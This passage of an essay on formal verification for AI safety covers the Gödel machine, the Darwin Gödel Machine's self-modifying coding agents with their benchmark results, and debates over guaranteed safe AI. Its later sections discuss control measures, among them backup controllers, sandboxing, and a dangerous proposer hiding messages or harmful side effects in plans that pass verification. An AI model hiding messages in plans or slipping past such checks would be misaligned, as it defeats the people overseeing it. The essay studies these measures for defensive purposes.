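| Actions covered | Cost per action with a policy | Cost per action with separate proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 5 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 5 |

Proving the policy saves work only after P/(p − c) = 2,500 actions, and N counts only the actions taken before the world model or the specification changes. If the agent has to prove the policy from scratch after every 1,000 actions, the proof never saves work, even over a million actions. But if each repair takes a tenth as much work as the original proof, the average over a million actions is about 2 per action, well below 5.

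Separate proofs can also become more attractive when proving takes less work. If P and p both fall to a quarter but the work of checking the conditions stays the same, the policy saves work only after 10,000 actions instead of 2,500. If they fall to a fifth, it never does.

A policy has to work in every situation it covers, including ones that never arise. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) criticises an earlier method by Marcus Hutter for this kind of waste, because it searches for programs that provably give the right answer for every input even when only one matters. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that once people have developed a good specification and good methods of proof, they could reuse them for many AI systems, and each new system would take much less work to verify.

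### The Gödel machine

Self-improvement is a useful test of these ideas, because Schmidhuber designed a system that demands proof of every change and other researchers later built one that doesn't. His Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and the utility it should maximise. The searcher generates possible rewrites until it can prove, for one of them, that

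    utility of making this rewrite now > utility of continuing the search

The right-hand side accounts for all the better rewrites the searcher might find later, so the proof also shows it isn't worth waiting for them. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal in this sense. But his theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, and he accepts that the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful with the axioms, time and memory available.

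He also explains why these proofs may be easier than they look. The machine only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time needed to install the change. A limited rewrite is often easier to justify than a complete one. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8.00pm, when the shops close at 8.30pm. It may be able to prove that it should leave now, even without time to work out the best route. The agent is applying design for verifiability to its own actions by choosing a modest plan whose benefit is easy to prove.

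Schmidhuber thought that the restriction to provable changes should not worry anyone, because if no proof exists that a change is useful, "humans cannot do much either". But people can often find out by trying the change. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this automatically, and the paper describes proving that most changes are beneficial as "impossible in practice". Even an extra tool for running tests, for example, may not help an AI agent write better code. The effect depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained, and a tool that works well in one setup may confuse the agent in another.

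Their system starts with a simple coding agent, built around a language model that stays fixed. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an earlier agent, favouring those that score well and have produced few new versions. The chosen agent studies records of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new version and keeps it in an archive if it still works and can edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

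Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of smaller tasks in several programming languages.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with the newer model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
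| SWE-bench, with the model o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gains carried over to other models and tasks, so at least some of the changes were real improvements. A system that could not prove any of the changes useful would have stayed at 20% on SWE-bench. Its provability gap would have been 30 percentage points, far larger than the performance loss in most verified software.

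On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the tasks used to find it but only 30.7% on the full set. Selecting agents by score favours some that were merely lucky or that suit those particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues add that if benchmarks leave out safety, the system could make harmful behaviour worse from one version to the next. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with strict time limits and recorded all changes.

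Zhang and colleagues' best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both. The Gödel machine could in principle accept a temporary loss, because its utility counts future rewards, but it would need a proof about discoveries that nobody had made yet. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that their system always built on its latest working version, it made less progress.

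Later systems have moved further from the original design, and none of the papers cited here describes a return to the Gödel machine's requirement of proof. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while it works. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and an earlier system called Gödel Agent can also change how they modify themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were fixed. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes that self-improving agents share their experience.

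However, usefulness and safety don't need the same kind of evidence. An agent could require proof only that a change is safe, and measure whether it is useful. Amin's gate for changes to an interpreter already works roughly like this, since it requires no proof that a change is useful.

### The case for demanding proof of safety

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to require proofs of safety wherever a powerful AI system could do serious harm. Drones, DNA synthesisers and the chips that run AI would contain secure hardware that blocks any action that lacks a valid proof. They mention a proof checker with only 300 lines of code, and point out that even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem.

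Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a broader family of designs called *guaranteed safe AI*. Each has a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier can prove that the probability of harm is below some limit, rather than that harm is impossible. Because the specification doesn't have to identify the best plan, these designs avoid part of the problem that defeated the Gödel machine.

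Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling such systems. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. They conclude that, because computers have only finitely many states, there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof.

If the axioms describe a machine completely and the machine is safe, its safety can in principle be proved, because a proof could go through all the states. But a machine with 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Failing to find a short enough proof therefore doesn't show that the machine is unsafe, or that an attacker could find a flaw.

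They also expect proofs to take little effort to produce, partly because finding a proof is much easier when the agent can split it into parts. If a proof has 40 steps with two options at each, there are about a trillion possible proofs. Two separate proofs of 20 steps have only about two million possibilities in total. AI agents have since written proofs much longer than seL4's, which supports the general prediction. But somebody has to choose the claim that connects the two halves of a split proof, as the researchers working on xv6 often did for their agents.

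Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people could replace a neural network with ordinary verified software that does the same job, without any "performance hit". They think neural networks are better than other programs at learning, but not at carrying out what they have learned. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which a tool worked out how a network added numbers and turned the network's method into Python code. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the code correctly adds any numbers.

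This approach differs from training a network for proof, so the large losses of accuracy in image recognition don't refute it. But addition has a short algorithm and an exact specification, which image recognition lacks. Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason to expect trouble with harder skills. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so a readable world model may be easier to write than a readable version of a skilled agent.

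### A model that is cautious but not exact

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One of them, Andrew Dickson, argues that proofs will only ever apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Ammann accepts that no model is perfect but argues that it doesn't have to be exact. A model may include only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature. If the temperature always stays below that limit, the agent can rely on the limit without knowing the actual temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way, by allowing for a range of possible behaviour and choosing a plan that is safe for all of it.

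A cautious model makes the agent less useful, because the more possibilities the model allows for, the fewer plans are safe in all of them. Ammann's example is a system that screens DNA for dangerous viruses. Dickson thinks such a system would have to simulate a virus in the human body. Ammann replies that it would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and to reject the DNA if one could. She notes that this rule would also block some helpful gene therapies. Those therapies would be part of the provability gap.

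Critics doubt that even this simpler check is possible. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In the discussion under Ammann's reply, Omohundro proposes an easier task instead. A board of experts would approve a list of safe DNA sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else, which engineers know much better how to prove. But the machine couldn't make anything new until the board had approved it, and the claim is weaker than the one in the 2023 paper, which called for designs "provably safe for humans".

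Dickson also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be enough if the system has a reliable backup. In one design, an advanced controller runs the system, and the verifier checks that a simpler controller could still bring it back to safety after the next couple of steps. If not, the simpler controller takes over immediately. For a car, this could mean checking that it can still stop in time. The method doesn't work for an irreversible action, such as releasing a living organism into the environment. The risk of model error also builds up over many short proofs, unless the system detects each error while it can still recover.

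A dangerous proposer might also hide a message or a harmful side effect in a plan that meets the specification. Ammann suggests requiring a second proof that no other plan meets it. The proposer could then only supply the one correct answer or refuse, which reveals at most one bit of information. This would make proof considerably harder. If many plans are acceptable, the specification has to single one out, perhaps the cheapest, and the proposer has to prove that no cheaper one exists. Proofs of that kind are often slow to check in today's optimisation solvers. Ammann says people could relax the requirement and only limit the proposer's freedom.

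Even a valid proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether the circuits in front of them match those in the proof. Ammann proposes using cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to link a proof to a particular machine. That hardware then becomes part of the trusted base.

The two sides agree to some extent about where the approach could work. Ammann recommends it for fields that scientists understand well and where small differences don't quickly grow into large ones, such as managing power grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it suits chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. In a comment on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite narrow, well-understood fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important.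 Ammann had already addressed part of this objection. She expects many narrow systems to add up to broad protection, for example by making power grids and widely used software harder to attack.

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that a developer who built only verified tools, instead of generally capable AI, would be unable to compete. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that shared specifications and methods will reduce this disadvantage. Tegmark instead wants to make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without a quantitative limit on its risk, much as companies can't sell drugs without safety data. Such a law would stop developers from gaining an advantage by skipping the proof, but it wouldn't make the proved systems more useful.

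Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications, and the flawed theorems and environment models of 2026 partly support him. Ammann expected AI to help people find such flaws, as an agent did for SafeJIT. But SafeJIT's model described processors and an operating system, which are documented in manuals. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that people can analyse formally, and cites earlier work in which researchers could measure a learned model's error. The paper presents its proposal as a vision for future research, so Hatfield-Dodds's request for a demonstration project remains unmet.
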